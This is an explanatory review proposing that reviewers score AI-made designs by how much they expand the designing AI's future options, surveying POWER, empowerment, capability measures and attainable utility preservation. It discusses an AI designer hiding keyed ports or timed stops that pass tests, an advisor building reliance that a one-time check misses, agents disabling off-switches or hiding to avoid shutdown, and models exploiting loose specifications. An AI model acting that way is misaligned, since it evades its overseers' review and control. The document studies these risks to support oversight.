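# Scoring AI-made designs by how much they enlarge the designing AI's future options

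## The problem and the proposed score

AI systems now design many things that people go on to build or run, such as programs, graphics and controllers for machines. The reviewer (the person, institution or weaker AI that decides whether to build a design) usually checks it against a specification, a list of conditions the finished object must meet. A design can meet every condition and still leave the AI that produced it better able to steer events later, for instance through a port that only the AI knows how to use. One proposal is for the reviewer to also give the design an option score, which is the range of things the designing AI, or designer, could bring about with the design in place minus the range it could bring about without it. A high score counts against the design.

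AI already does enough of this work for the question to be practical. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's statement that AI models prompted in ordinary language produced over 30% of its software. In visual design, *DesignTaste* (2026) compared the output of six AI models with award-winning human work. One of the models, ArtArk, had a higher mean score than the human work when originality counted for the default 30% of the mark. On posters, it kept that lead until originality counted for more than about 43%. These scores measure quality rather than AI's share of the work, but they suggest why clients might hand more of the work over.

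### What a specification leaves open

The most exact account of the gap comes from software engineers who write specifications in formal logic and prove, with a machine checking each step, that a program complies. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) describes a formal specification as picking out a family of possible implementations, and development as choosing one of them. In one of its examples, a machine receives numbers and must report the largest so far. The specification describes a machine that stores every number, while the paper's implementation keeps only the current maximum. The implementation complies because both machines give the same outputs for the same inputs. A program that stored the whole list would also comply. If the numbers were confidential, the choice between them would matter a good deal, but a proof of compliance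 would be equally valid for either.

Such a proof compares inputs and outputs. It does not cover running time, memory use, or anything the specification's author did not think to mention. Jaeger and Hardin doubt that anyone can fully formalise a complete system. They also consider a malicious developer who plants a trap in the system and delivers it with a machine-checked proof of compliance.

The problem is clearer when a program has to keep a secret. Suppose the program holds a secret number, and its specification requires it to print a number but doesn't say which. A program that prints the secret meets the specification. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, where "refinement" is the step from specification to program. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the paradox to the freedom the specification leaves, since somebody has to settle each open choice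 and one way of settling it reveals the secret.

This gap already affects programs written by AI models. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write both the program and the proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified software. The researchers inspected a random sample of their translated specifications by hand and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. For instance, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only a sorted list without duplicates. The researchers also screened the models' answers for cheating strategies identified during the experiments. They withheld their unit tests from the models, because a model that sees the tests can easily write code that passes them all. *AxDafny* (2026), which describes a later system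 for writing verified code, warns that a proof can give developers false confidence if the specification is incomplete or misses what the user wanted.

An empty list gives the model nothing to use later, so these shortcuts are not evidence that models choose designs to gain future influence. They do support the weaker claim that specifications allow unintended solutions and models find them, and that claim is enough to establish the problem.

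### Four pump controllers

A small invented case makes the room visible. A water company asks an AI to design the controller for a pump. The specification has one line: the pump must pump normally under test. Once the controller is in place, the pump can do three things that matter to anyone, namely run normally, run slowly or stop. The AI could submit any of these:

- The sealed controller has no way in. It leaves only the outcome "normal".
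- The open-port controller accepts messages. Whoever sends one can choose normal, slow or stop.
- The keyed-port controller offers the same three choices, but only to the holder of a secret key. It ignores everyone else.
- The timed controller has no port at all. It stops the pump on a set date, whatever anyone does.

All four designs pass. The company's engineers run the pump under load for a few weeks, well before the set date, and send no commands, so it works normally. More testing would help with some designs more than others. An engineer who sent a few stray messages would soon discover the open port, but the keyed port would not respond until someone happened on the key.

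The company could write a stricter specification, such as "pumps normally at all times and ignores every message", which would exclude three of the four controllers. But it would also exclude a remote shut-off that the company's own engineers may want, and it would work only against tricks the company has already imagined. Jaeger and Hardin separate safety, which mostly deals with random events, from security, which deals with malicious actions. Tests sample the conditions that a pump is likely to meet, which suits safety, but a designer's choice among the controllers that pass isn't random. The option score is supposed to help by measuring the consequences for the designer, so that the reviewer doesn't have to list the possible mechanisms in advance.

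### States, actions and value

To turn "what the designer could bring about" into a number, the proposal needs a way to describe choices over time. The standard one is the Markov decision process, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses to study when AI agents gain from acquiring power.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as that the pump is running, the port is open, and the designer is online. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as sending a message. The process assigns each possible next state a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a full plan that specifies an action for every state.

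A reward function gives each state a number, and any such function can represent a possible goal. For example, someone who wants the pump off would give 1 to every state in which it has stopped and 0 to the rest, while someone who wants water would do the reverse.

Since a plan runs through many states, its rewards have to add up, and most models give less weight to later ones. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 does this by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t:

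total = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the present state, s₁ the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, or about 3.5 if the rewards start ten steps from now. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient and values a port that becomes useful in five years nearly as much as one that works today.

The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy achieves from there. Turner and colleagues interpret optimal value as the agent's ability to achieve a particular goal, and power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. Their theory assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, and they mostly leave learned, real-world policies to future work. The assumption has some appeal for a reviewer, because a designer that plans perfectly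 is the one to worry about, but the score may then count options that a real system would never manage to use.

### The formula and its inputs

In words, the option score is the designer's range of options if the reviewer builds the design, minus its range of options under the baseline. In symbols:

S(d) = M(d; G, A, K) − M(b; G, A, K)

Here d is the world that contains the built design and b is the baseline world. A positive score means building the design expands the designer's options, zero means no change, and a negative score means it reduces them. The reviewer has to supply five things to calculate the score.

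- M is the measure, which turns a situation into an amount of options. Two candidates are POWER, Turner and colleagues' average of attainable value over many goals, and empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into future states.
- b is the baseline. It might be a world in which nobody builds anything, or one with a plain reference design such as the sealed controller.
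- G is the set of goals, each a reward function, against which to judge the designer's reach.
- A is the action set, the list of things the designer can do after the design is built.
- K is what the designer knows and others may not, such as the key to a port.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) starts from the set of futures that an agent can induce. If one situation offers every future that another offers and more, any reasonable measure will rank it at least as high. The choice of measure matters more when each situation offers something the other lacks, as with a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can travel anywhere. Measures can disagree about such cases, so the reviewer has to say which kind of reach matters. Oberman also requires a measure to reflect how far the agent can steer outcomes, not whether it happens to get the outcome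 it wants. For example, a designer that wanted the pump to run normally would be satisfied with the sealed controller even though the designer would control nothing.

Because the score is measured against a baseline, it reflects how much a design adds to the designer's power, not the total. If the designer already runs the company's whole control network, an open port on one pump may add nothing, and the score will be low even though the designer has enormous power. A low score therefore doesn't show that the designer is harmless.

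Goals, actions and knowledge all describe the designer, and a reviewer cannot determine them from the drawings. The same open-port controller would score high for an AI with a network connection and zero for an AI whose owners switch it off after delivery. Unlike weight or cost, the option score therefore depends on both the design and assumptions about who made it and what that designer can do next.

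The action set looks like the hardest of the three to pin down. Turner's method for limiting an agent's side effects raises a related difficulty, because it tracks changes in the agent's own abilities, although people care about losing theirs. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested that this might be because the agent's possible actions are already known. Turner agreed that this was a big part of it and added that the human's action space is hard to measure or quantify. A reviewer who scores designs doesn't have a known set of actions to work from, even though the designer is an AI, because nobody has a list of what it will be able to do in three years or whom it will be able to ask.

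In return, the reviewer does not have to determine whether the designer means harm. An honest AI that added the keyed port for maintenance and a scheming one that added it for leverage would receive the same score, given the same actions and knowledge. This will produce some false alarms, but it also means that a designer cannot lower its score by giving a good account of its motives.

### What exists and what does not

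The AI literature up to autumn 2026 appears to contain no method that scores finished designs by how much they increase the designer's options. Engineering design and computer security have their own scoring methods, and a similar one could exist there under another name.

Published scores for AI-made designs don't measure how a design affects the future options of the model that made it. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (2026) tests presentations, graphics, animations and web interfaces against task specifications, partly with pass/fail items. GPT-6 Astra led in all four groups, with scores from 67 on web interfaces to 72 on static graphics. *DesignTaste* grades qualities such as originality and visual organisation. Both benchmarks measure how good the object is for its user.

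Researchers also have measures of options, but they apply them to agents. POWER is a property of the state an agent occupies. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals while it carries out a task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests empowerment as a measure of an AI agent's causal impact, ranging from only observing its environment to almost fully controlling it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead has the AI promote a measure of human power. The possible side effects it lists include an AI that sometimes refuses to let people pause it, and growing inequality of power between individual humans and AI systems.

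Applying these measures to designs also requires treating the reviewer's decision to build as an event that moves the designer from one state to another. This is easy in principle because the formula only compares two situations. No one has tested whether the resulting numbers would separate harmless designs from dangerous ones.

Oberman's paper, which concerns an AI that can act only by giving advice, comes closest to the proposal. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Oberman defines the advisor's power as the greatest distance, over all the messages it could send, between the course of events with the advisor and the course without it. This power is zero when the messages change nothing. Like the option score, the measure needs no theory of the AI's goals and compares the world with the AI's contribution to a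 default world. But Oberman's advisor keeps sending messages, whereas a designer hands over an object and may never touch it again. Oberman also measures distance from the default, while the option score measures the difference between two ranges of options.

One of Oberman's results should worry anyone who plans to score a design only once, before building it. An advisor's messages can increase reliance on it over time, so a limit that inspectors verify only at the start may not hold later. In the paper's smallest example, a message that builds reliance reduces the advisor's approval by 0.1 units now but closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, which earns more approval in every later round. With a discount rate of 0.95, the best strategy builds reliance if sessions last 16 rounds but not if they last 15. An inspector who checked only the starting level of reliance would see the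 same figure in both cases. The proof covers advice, not pumps, but a water company can also come to depend on a controller and on whoever knows how to repair it, which would increase the designer's options after the reviewer has filed the score.

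## Three formulas for an agent's range of options

To calculate an option score, a reviewer first has to choose the measure, M. The AI literature has three main candidates: POWER, empowerment, and a newer measure of an agent's capability to attain goals. All three rank the open-port pump controller above the sealed one, but they can rank other designs differently.

### The value of keeping a choice open

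Economists studied this problem first. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley to build a dam. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own when the decision-maker will know more later.

Suppose the dam is worth 6, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. Someone who must decide today builds the dam, because 6 is more than the valley's average value of 5. Someone who can wait for the answer keeps the valley if it is worth 10 and builds the dam if it is worth 0, which gives (10 + 6)/2 = 8 on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 2, provided the delay causes no loss. Under that condition, choosing the best option after learning the answer never gives a lower average than choosing the option with the best average today.

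Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this idea into a theorem about menus. A person first picks a menu and later picks one item from it. If the person's taste is fixed and known, a menu is worth as much as its best item, so merging two menus gives nothing beyond the better of the two. Kreps allowed the merged menu to be strictly better than either one, as it would be for a diner who doesn't yet know whether they will want fish or steak. He imposed two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it, and if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu must bring none either. Anyone whose preferences satisfy both conditions behaves as if they valued a menu A by the formula

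V(A) = Σᵢ pᵢ × max{uᵢ(x) : x in A}

Here each i is a taste the person might turn out to have, pᵢ is its weight, and uᵢ(x) is the worth of item x to someone with that taste. The formula takes the worth of the best item for each taste and averages these values using the weights pᵢ.

Kreps worked backwards from a person's choices to the tastes behind them, and economists have since asked how much they can infer from those choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enriched the set of options so that a person's preferences determine the list of possible tastes essentially uniquely. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who wants no dessert on it. Kreps's formula can't represent the dieter's preference, because adding an item can never lower a maximum.

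The weights are harder to recover. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) notes that existing representations of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have. Only the product of pᵢ and uᵢ enters the formula, so doubling the probability of a taste has the same effect as doubling its intensity. A reviewer has even less evidence, since nobody watches the designer choose between menus. The reviewer has to list the possible goals, and doubling the rewards for "stop the pump" has the same effect as counting that goal twice.

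### POWER: an average over goals

Turner and colleagues' POWER has the same form as Kreps's formula, with plans in place of menu items and reward functions in place of tastes. Each plan determines how much discounted time the agent expects to spend in each state, and a reward function puts a value on that time. The definition is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ; R) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, γ is the discount rate, and V* is the optimal value for a reward function R drawn from a distribution the reviewer chooses. The maximum is inside the average, as in Kreps's formula, so the agent learns its goal before it picks its plan.

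The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward simply for being in state s, and no action can change it. Later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). That sum is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is an average reward per step, from the next step onwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

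For the pump, suppose it is running normally when the designer gets its first chance to act. One message can put it in any condition that the controller allows, and it stays there until the next message. Only the pump's condition matters. The reviewer draws a reward for each condition, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The designer's best plan is to move the pump to the condition with the highest reward and leave it there, so POWER is the expected highest of k draws, where k is the number of conditions within reach. All k draws fall below x with probability xᵏ, and the expected highest is therefore

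1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

The sealed controller allows one condition and the open-port controller allows three, so the designer's POWER is 1/2 with the sealed controller and 3/4 with the open-port controller. The open-port controller's option score is 1/4 relative to the sealed baseline.

A designer with no control has a POWER of 1/2, which is the average reward from an outcome it cannot influence. This amount cancels when the reviewer subtracts the baseline. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER cannot exceed the expected highest reward over all states. An agent reaches that limit if it can move to any state in one step and stay there. The open port allows this for the three pump conditions.

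POWER also reflects how soon the designer can act and how long it can hold an outcome. If the port opens only after t steps, POWER is 1/2 + γᵗ/4. With one step a day, a port that opens after 60 days adds about 0.14 when γ = 0.99 but less than 0.001 when γ = 0.9, so a reviewer who assumes an impatient designer (a low γ) would miss the port almost entirely.

In one of Turner and colleagues' small environments, the agent can stay in its present state or step to a neighbouring one, from which it must return at once. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9, against 0.67 for an agent that could stay in either state. The equivalent for the pump would be a port that can stop the pump and a safety circuit that restarts it one step later.

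### Empowerment: the capacity of a channel

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) starts from the observation that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. The paper measures an agent's options in terms of information, without reference to goals.

The unit is the bit, and the starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If S is the next state and p(s) is the probability of each possibility, then

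H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

This is 0 when the next state is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin, and log₂ k for k equally likely states. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the action A. The difference between the two is the mutual information between actions and states:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Its size depends on how the agent behaves, because an agent that always sends the same message conveys nothing. Empowerment takes the largest value that any mixture of actions could produce:

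E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Communications engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It measures what the agent could do, and Salge and colleagues stress that the agent need not behave in the way that achieves the maximum.

If every action has a definite result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. With the sealed controller, the designer can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. The open port gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A two-condition port gives 1 bit, even if a safety circuit undoes every stop one step later, because the designer can still bring about both conditions. POWER was lower in that case because it also depends on how long the outcome lasts.

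The reviewer must also choose how many steps, n, to look ahead. Salge and colleagues treat each sequence of n actions as one large action and look at the final state. They apply no discounting, so a port that opens after 60 days adds nothing to a 30-day calculation but counts in full in a 90-day one.

The original definition could mislead a reviewer because it measures the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings, which combines the agent's influence with its ability to notice that influence. A designer that could stop the pump but would never learn whether it had stopped would have zero empowerment. For safety, S should be the actual condition of the pump.

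### Capability: the goals an agent can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure closer to the everyday idea of power, which is roughly the number of goals someone can attain. They designed it for humans, as part of an objective for AI systems that protects human power, but the formula works for any agent. A goal here is a set of states. For each goal g, the capability C(s, g) equals 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it equals γ times the expected capability at the next step, and it is 0 if the process ends without success. For example, a goal that the agent is sure to reach in t steps has a capability of γᵗ. The measure then combines all the goals:

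I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with the sum running over all goals g

An agent that can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits. If the three goals are for the pump to be running normally, running slowly or stopped at the end of the year, then with no discounting the sealed controller gives log₂ 1 = 0 and the open port gives log₂ 3, the same as for empowerment. A discount over the year would multiply every capability by the same factor, so both values would shift by the same amount and the option score would not change.

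The later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formula from conditions that a measure of power ought to satisfy. Adding an unattainable goal should not change an agent's measured power. Delaying every goal equally should not change which of two situations ranks higher, and this condition leads to applying an exponent ζ to each capability. When an agent faces two unconnected situations, its total power should be the sum of its power in each, which requires the logarithm.

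Heitzig and Potham set the exponent ζ above 1 because they think reliable control should count for more, and they suggest ζ = 2. They compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes. With ζ = 2, the first person's options give 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. The second person can reach four outcomes with probability 1/2 each, which gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

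POWER and empowerment both assume that the agent makes the best use of its position. Capability depends on a model of how the agent would pursue each goal, including its mistakes. The later paper considers a person who picks the right option e^β times as often as any particular wrong one. That person's power is greatest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is around six when β and ζ are both 2. Adding more options reduces the person's power because the extra confusion outweighs the benefit of more choice. This is sensible for a menu aimed at people, but if a reviewer modelled the designer as similarly error-prone, adding commands to a port could lower its score, so it is safer to assume that the designer makes no mistakes.

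The table below applies the three definitions to five small cases. Each outcome is permanent once the designer chooses it. POWER uses independent uniform rewards, and capability uses ζ = 2 with no discounting.

| What the designer can do | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Capability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sealed controller) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose one of three outcomes (open port) | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
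| Choose for two pumps separately (two open ports) | 0.90 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Choose between two certain outcomes | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose once between two coin tosses | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |

The measures differ most clearly when outcomes depend on coin tosses. Empowerment is the same as when outcomes are certain, because an observer can still tell from the outcome which command the designer sent. POWER falls a little, and capability falls to the level of the sealed controller. By the capability measure, then, an unreliable port is no better for the designer than no port, which is probably wrong if the designer has several goals that a gamble would serve. But a reviewer who worries mainly about a designer executing a precise plan might reasonably give unreliable control less weight.

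When designs are scored one at a time, the POWER a new port adds depends on how many ports are already in place. Each new port adds 1.58 bits, but POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.75 with the first port, to 0.90 with the second and to 0.96 with the third, so the gains shrink from 0.25 to 0.15 to 0.06. A reviewer who rejects any design that adds more than 0.1 to POWER would reject the first two ports but approve the third if the others were already in place. The gains shrink because a separate reward is drawn for every combination of pump conditions. If goals instead add up separate rewards for each pump, every port adds the same amount.

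### Where the measures disagree

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how empowerment and capability relate. They connect the two through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between an agent's goal and the course of events. In other words, it is how much an observer could learn about what the agent wanted by watching what happened. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

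floor from capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual actions ≤ empowerment

The right-hand inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over many possible behaviours, and the agent's actual behaviour is one of them. The middle one holds because a goal can affect events only through the agent's actions. The left-hand one holds because an observer could always guess that the agent wanted whatever happened. If the agent usually succeeds, that guess is usually right, so events must carry a good deal of information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the rate of correct guesses into a minimum number of bits, which is the floor.

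Only this floor is guaranteed to lie below empowerment. The capability measure can be larger than empowerment, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that in one-step problems with a perfectly rational agent and ζ = 1, the measure is at least as large as empowerment.

In the pump example, the goals are the three end-of-year conditions, with one message to choose between them. All four quantities are then 0 with the sealed controller and 1.58 bits with the open port. This example is too simple to distinguish the quantities, so the paper constructs cases in which one quantity is large while the one below it is zero. The paper discloses that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, derived the mathematics and wrote the code, and that other AI instances looked for errors. The theorem therefore deserves an independent check, but the examples are small enough to verify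 by hand.

#### Influence over things that don't matter

In one of the examples, the agent's goal is to enter a particular one of four rooms. There is also a board with seven switches that don't affect any goal. In the first version, only the switches work. At each of three steps the agent can flip any switch or wait, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. In the second version, only the doors work. The agent can enter any of the four rooms at any of three steps, or never, which makes 13 histories and about 3.70 bits, and every goal is attainable. Empowerment is thus more than twice as high in the first version, where the agent can't achieve any goal. The first version also scores higher if only final states are counted, as Salge and colleagues do, at 6 bits against 2.32.

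Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI assistant might maximise a person's empowerment by giving them useless switches. A reviewer would have the opposite problem, because useless options would count against a design. Suppose the sealed pump controller has three indicator lights that the designer can set remotely. Their eight patterns give the designer 3 bits of empowerment, nearly twice as much as the open port that can stop the pump. A reviewer who set a limit of 2 bits would reject the controller with the lights and approve the one with the open port.

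POWER doesn't automatically avoid this problem. Turner and colleagues report cases in which POWER gives intuitive verdicts and empowerment does not, but POWER's verdicts depend heavily on the goals. If the reviewer draws an independent reward for every pattern of lights, the sealed controller with lights has a POWER of 0.89 (8/9) and still outranks the open port at 0.75. If the goals concern only the pump, the controller's POWER falls back to 0.50. Capability likewise depends on which goals are on the list. With any measure that includes goals, the reviewer can avoid the problem by leaving irrelevant things out of the goals.

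But leaving things out is also risky. The lights, for example, could send signals to another system that controls something important. They are irrelevant only if the reviewer is right about what the designer could use them for. Empowerment needs no list of goals, so it would at least draw attention to them. So it may make sense to use empowerment to search for unexpected channels and a goal-based measure to judge how much each one matters.

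#### Swapped buttons

The paper's other main example has two goals and an interface that produces the requested outcome 90% of the time and the same failure the other 10%, whatever the agent asked for. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the two outcomes are swapped, so that asking for one produces the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well as before. But the agent's success rate drops from 90% to zero, so the floor from capability drops from 0.53 bits to zero.

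Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only measures tied to attainment can guarantee that a person retains power. That seems right for a person facing an interface that somebody else has rewired, but it does not apply to a designer that did the rewiring. In the example, the agent keeps pressing the same buttons after the swap, whereas a designer that knew about the swap would press the other button and succeed 90% of the time. The swap does not change POWER or empowerment, because both assume the best use of whatever interface exists, and for this purpose that is the correct result. The reviewer therefore has to calculate capability for a designer that knows what it built. If the reviewer instead modelled the designer as a user unaware of the swap, the capability score would be zero, and a pump whose "slow" command stops it and whose "stop" command slows it would look harmless.

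#### Success without a choice

Capability can also count outcomes that the agent does nothing to cause. If the goals are "the pump runs normally at some point this year" and "the pump stops at some point this year", the timed controller satisfies both by stopping the pump on its set date. Without discounting, the formula then gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even though the designer has no choice to make and its POWER and empowerment are the same as with the sealed controller. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper suggests choosing goals so that every course of events satisfies exactly one of them. The end-of-year goals used earlier do this, and they give the timed controller 0 bits.

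For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a correction that compares the agent's success rate with the rate chance would produce. If "the pump runs slowly at some point this year" is added as a third goal, a designer with the timed controller who pursues a randomly chosen goal succeeds two times in three. The same course of events would satisfy a randomly picked goal just as often, so pursuing a goal adds nothing and the corrected figure is 0. With the open port, the designer always succeeds and the chance rate is 5/9, so the corrected figure is log₂(9/5), or about 0.85 bits. The correction shows only whether the designer's choices make a difference, and a timed stop may still be exactly what the designer wanted.

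#### How often the measures agree

These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the agent had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The four quantities were in the predicted order in all 50,000 states. The capability measure averaged 1.23 bits, empowerment 0.59, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27.

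They then compared which state ranked first on each measure. Empowerment and revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments. Revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%, as did revelation and capability, because the floor rises and falls with capability here. They liken these figures to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement, since picking one of 50 states at random would match only 2% of the time. Most disagreements were also small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation, and it was in the top tenth in 88% of environments.

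The full rankings agreed more closely than their top places suggest. The paper reports Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor, so the measures put about 88% and 79% of pairs, respectively, in the same order. If designs resembled these random environments, a reviewer who compared two designs by empowerment rather than capability would reverse their order about one time in five. Such reversals would matter less to someone who uses a measure only to pick the top tenth of a large batch for closer inspection.

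Real designs could well produce more disagreement. Every outcome in the simulations was somebody's goal and no buttons were swapped, so the two mechanisms behind the paper's main examples were absent. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and a real controller has far more than eight actions and five outcomes. The simulations lasted a single step, so they could not show differences over delay or how long an outcome lasts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did not include POWER in the comparison, so it is still unknown how often it would pick out the same designs as the other two.

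## Measuring an increase: attainable utility and the choice of baseline

POWER, empowerment and capability each describe a single situation, but an option score compares two, so the reviewer must also choose a baseline. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's method for limiting an agent's side effects, requires the same choice. AUP evaluates actions rather than designs, but its developers tried several baselines and recorded how each one fails.

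### How the penalty works

The developers of a factory robot might reward it for delivering a box but forget to mention the expensive machine in its way. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) wanted such a robot to go round the machine without a rule about machines. They reasoned that a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the goal the developers should have specified. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue other goals therefore tends to leave its developers a chance to correct their mistake.

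The calculation has six steps:

1. The developers write a task reward, R(s, a), for taking action a in state s.
2. They add some auxiliary reward functions, which represent other goals. The agent doesn't pursue these.
3. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the value it could obtain by taking action a now and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. It makes the same estimate for ∅, which means doing nothing for one step.
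4. It takes the size of the difference between the two estimates, ignoring the sign, and adds up these differences over all the auxiliary goals.
5. It divides by the total for doing nothing, so that doubling every auxiliary reward has no effect.
6. It multiplies the result by a weight, λ, and subtracts it from the task reward.

In symbols:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

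Suppose the robot's auxiliary values add up to 200 if it waits. Smashing the machine reduces each of them, and the total falls to 150. The drop is 50/200 = 0.25 of the waiting total, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty for smashing the machine is about 0.17. If the robot loses less than that in delayed reward by taking a detour, it takes the detour. Turner and his co-authors describe λ loosely as the developers' belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

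Because AUP ignores the sign of a change, it also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that first proposed AUP, distinguishes actions that shrink the range of attainable outcomes, compared with doing nothing, from actions that enlarge it. A penalty on losses alone would miss the second kind. For example, an agent that hides to avoid being shut down keeps its ability to pursue almost every goal, so it would receive no penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this field, considers the agent's incentive not to amass power a bonus of AUP, but creating that incentive is the main purpose of the option score.

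### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

The 2019 experiments used five small grids, in which the agent could move in four directions or stay where it was. Each grid had one trap:

- In Options, the quickest route pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck for good.
- In Damage, a person is pacing across the route.
- In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the off-switch.
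- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and it shouldn't put the vase back afterwards.
- In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent shouldn't block it.

The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, though it never observed that loss. The researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. They set λ to 0.67 and the discount rate γ to 0.996. They also changed one part of the method at a time and compared the method with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for losing access to states.

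| Version | Levels failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | None |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP with inaction throughout as baseline | Offset |
| AUP that penalises only decreases | Correction |
| AUP that compares only one step | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |

The one-step version fails because an agent that waits one step can still disable its off-switch afterwards, a problem that matters later for designs. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on, worth 1 per step. Disabling the off-switch now secures 1/(1 − γ) = 250, and disabling it after waiting one step secures 249. The difference is only 1, although an agent that kept waiting would be shut down. Full AUP avoids this by using a model of the level to look nine steps ahead and compare acting once and then waiting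 with waiting the whole time.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and damage to unrelated green patterns counted as a side effect. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which they did not design by hand. They trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random play to compress each screen into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for a million steps to estimate the value of this reward. Over another 3.9 million steps, it learned the task with the penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

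| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell did better on side effects in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward in all four tasks and usually none in the last. Turner later cited this work as a demonstration that AUP scales to complex environments. The results support that claim for games, although the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Nobody could explain why one auxiliary goal worked so well, or why four or eight worked worse.

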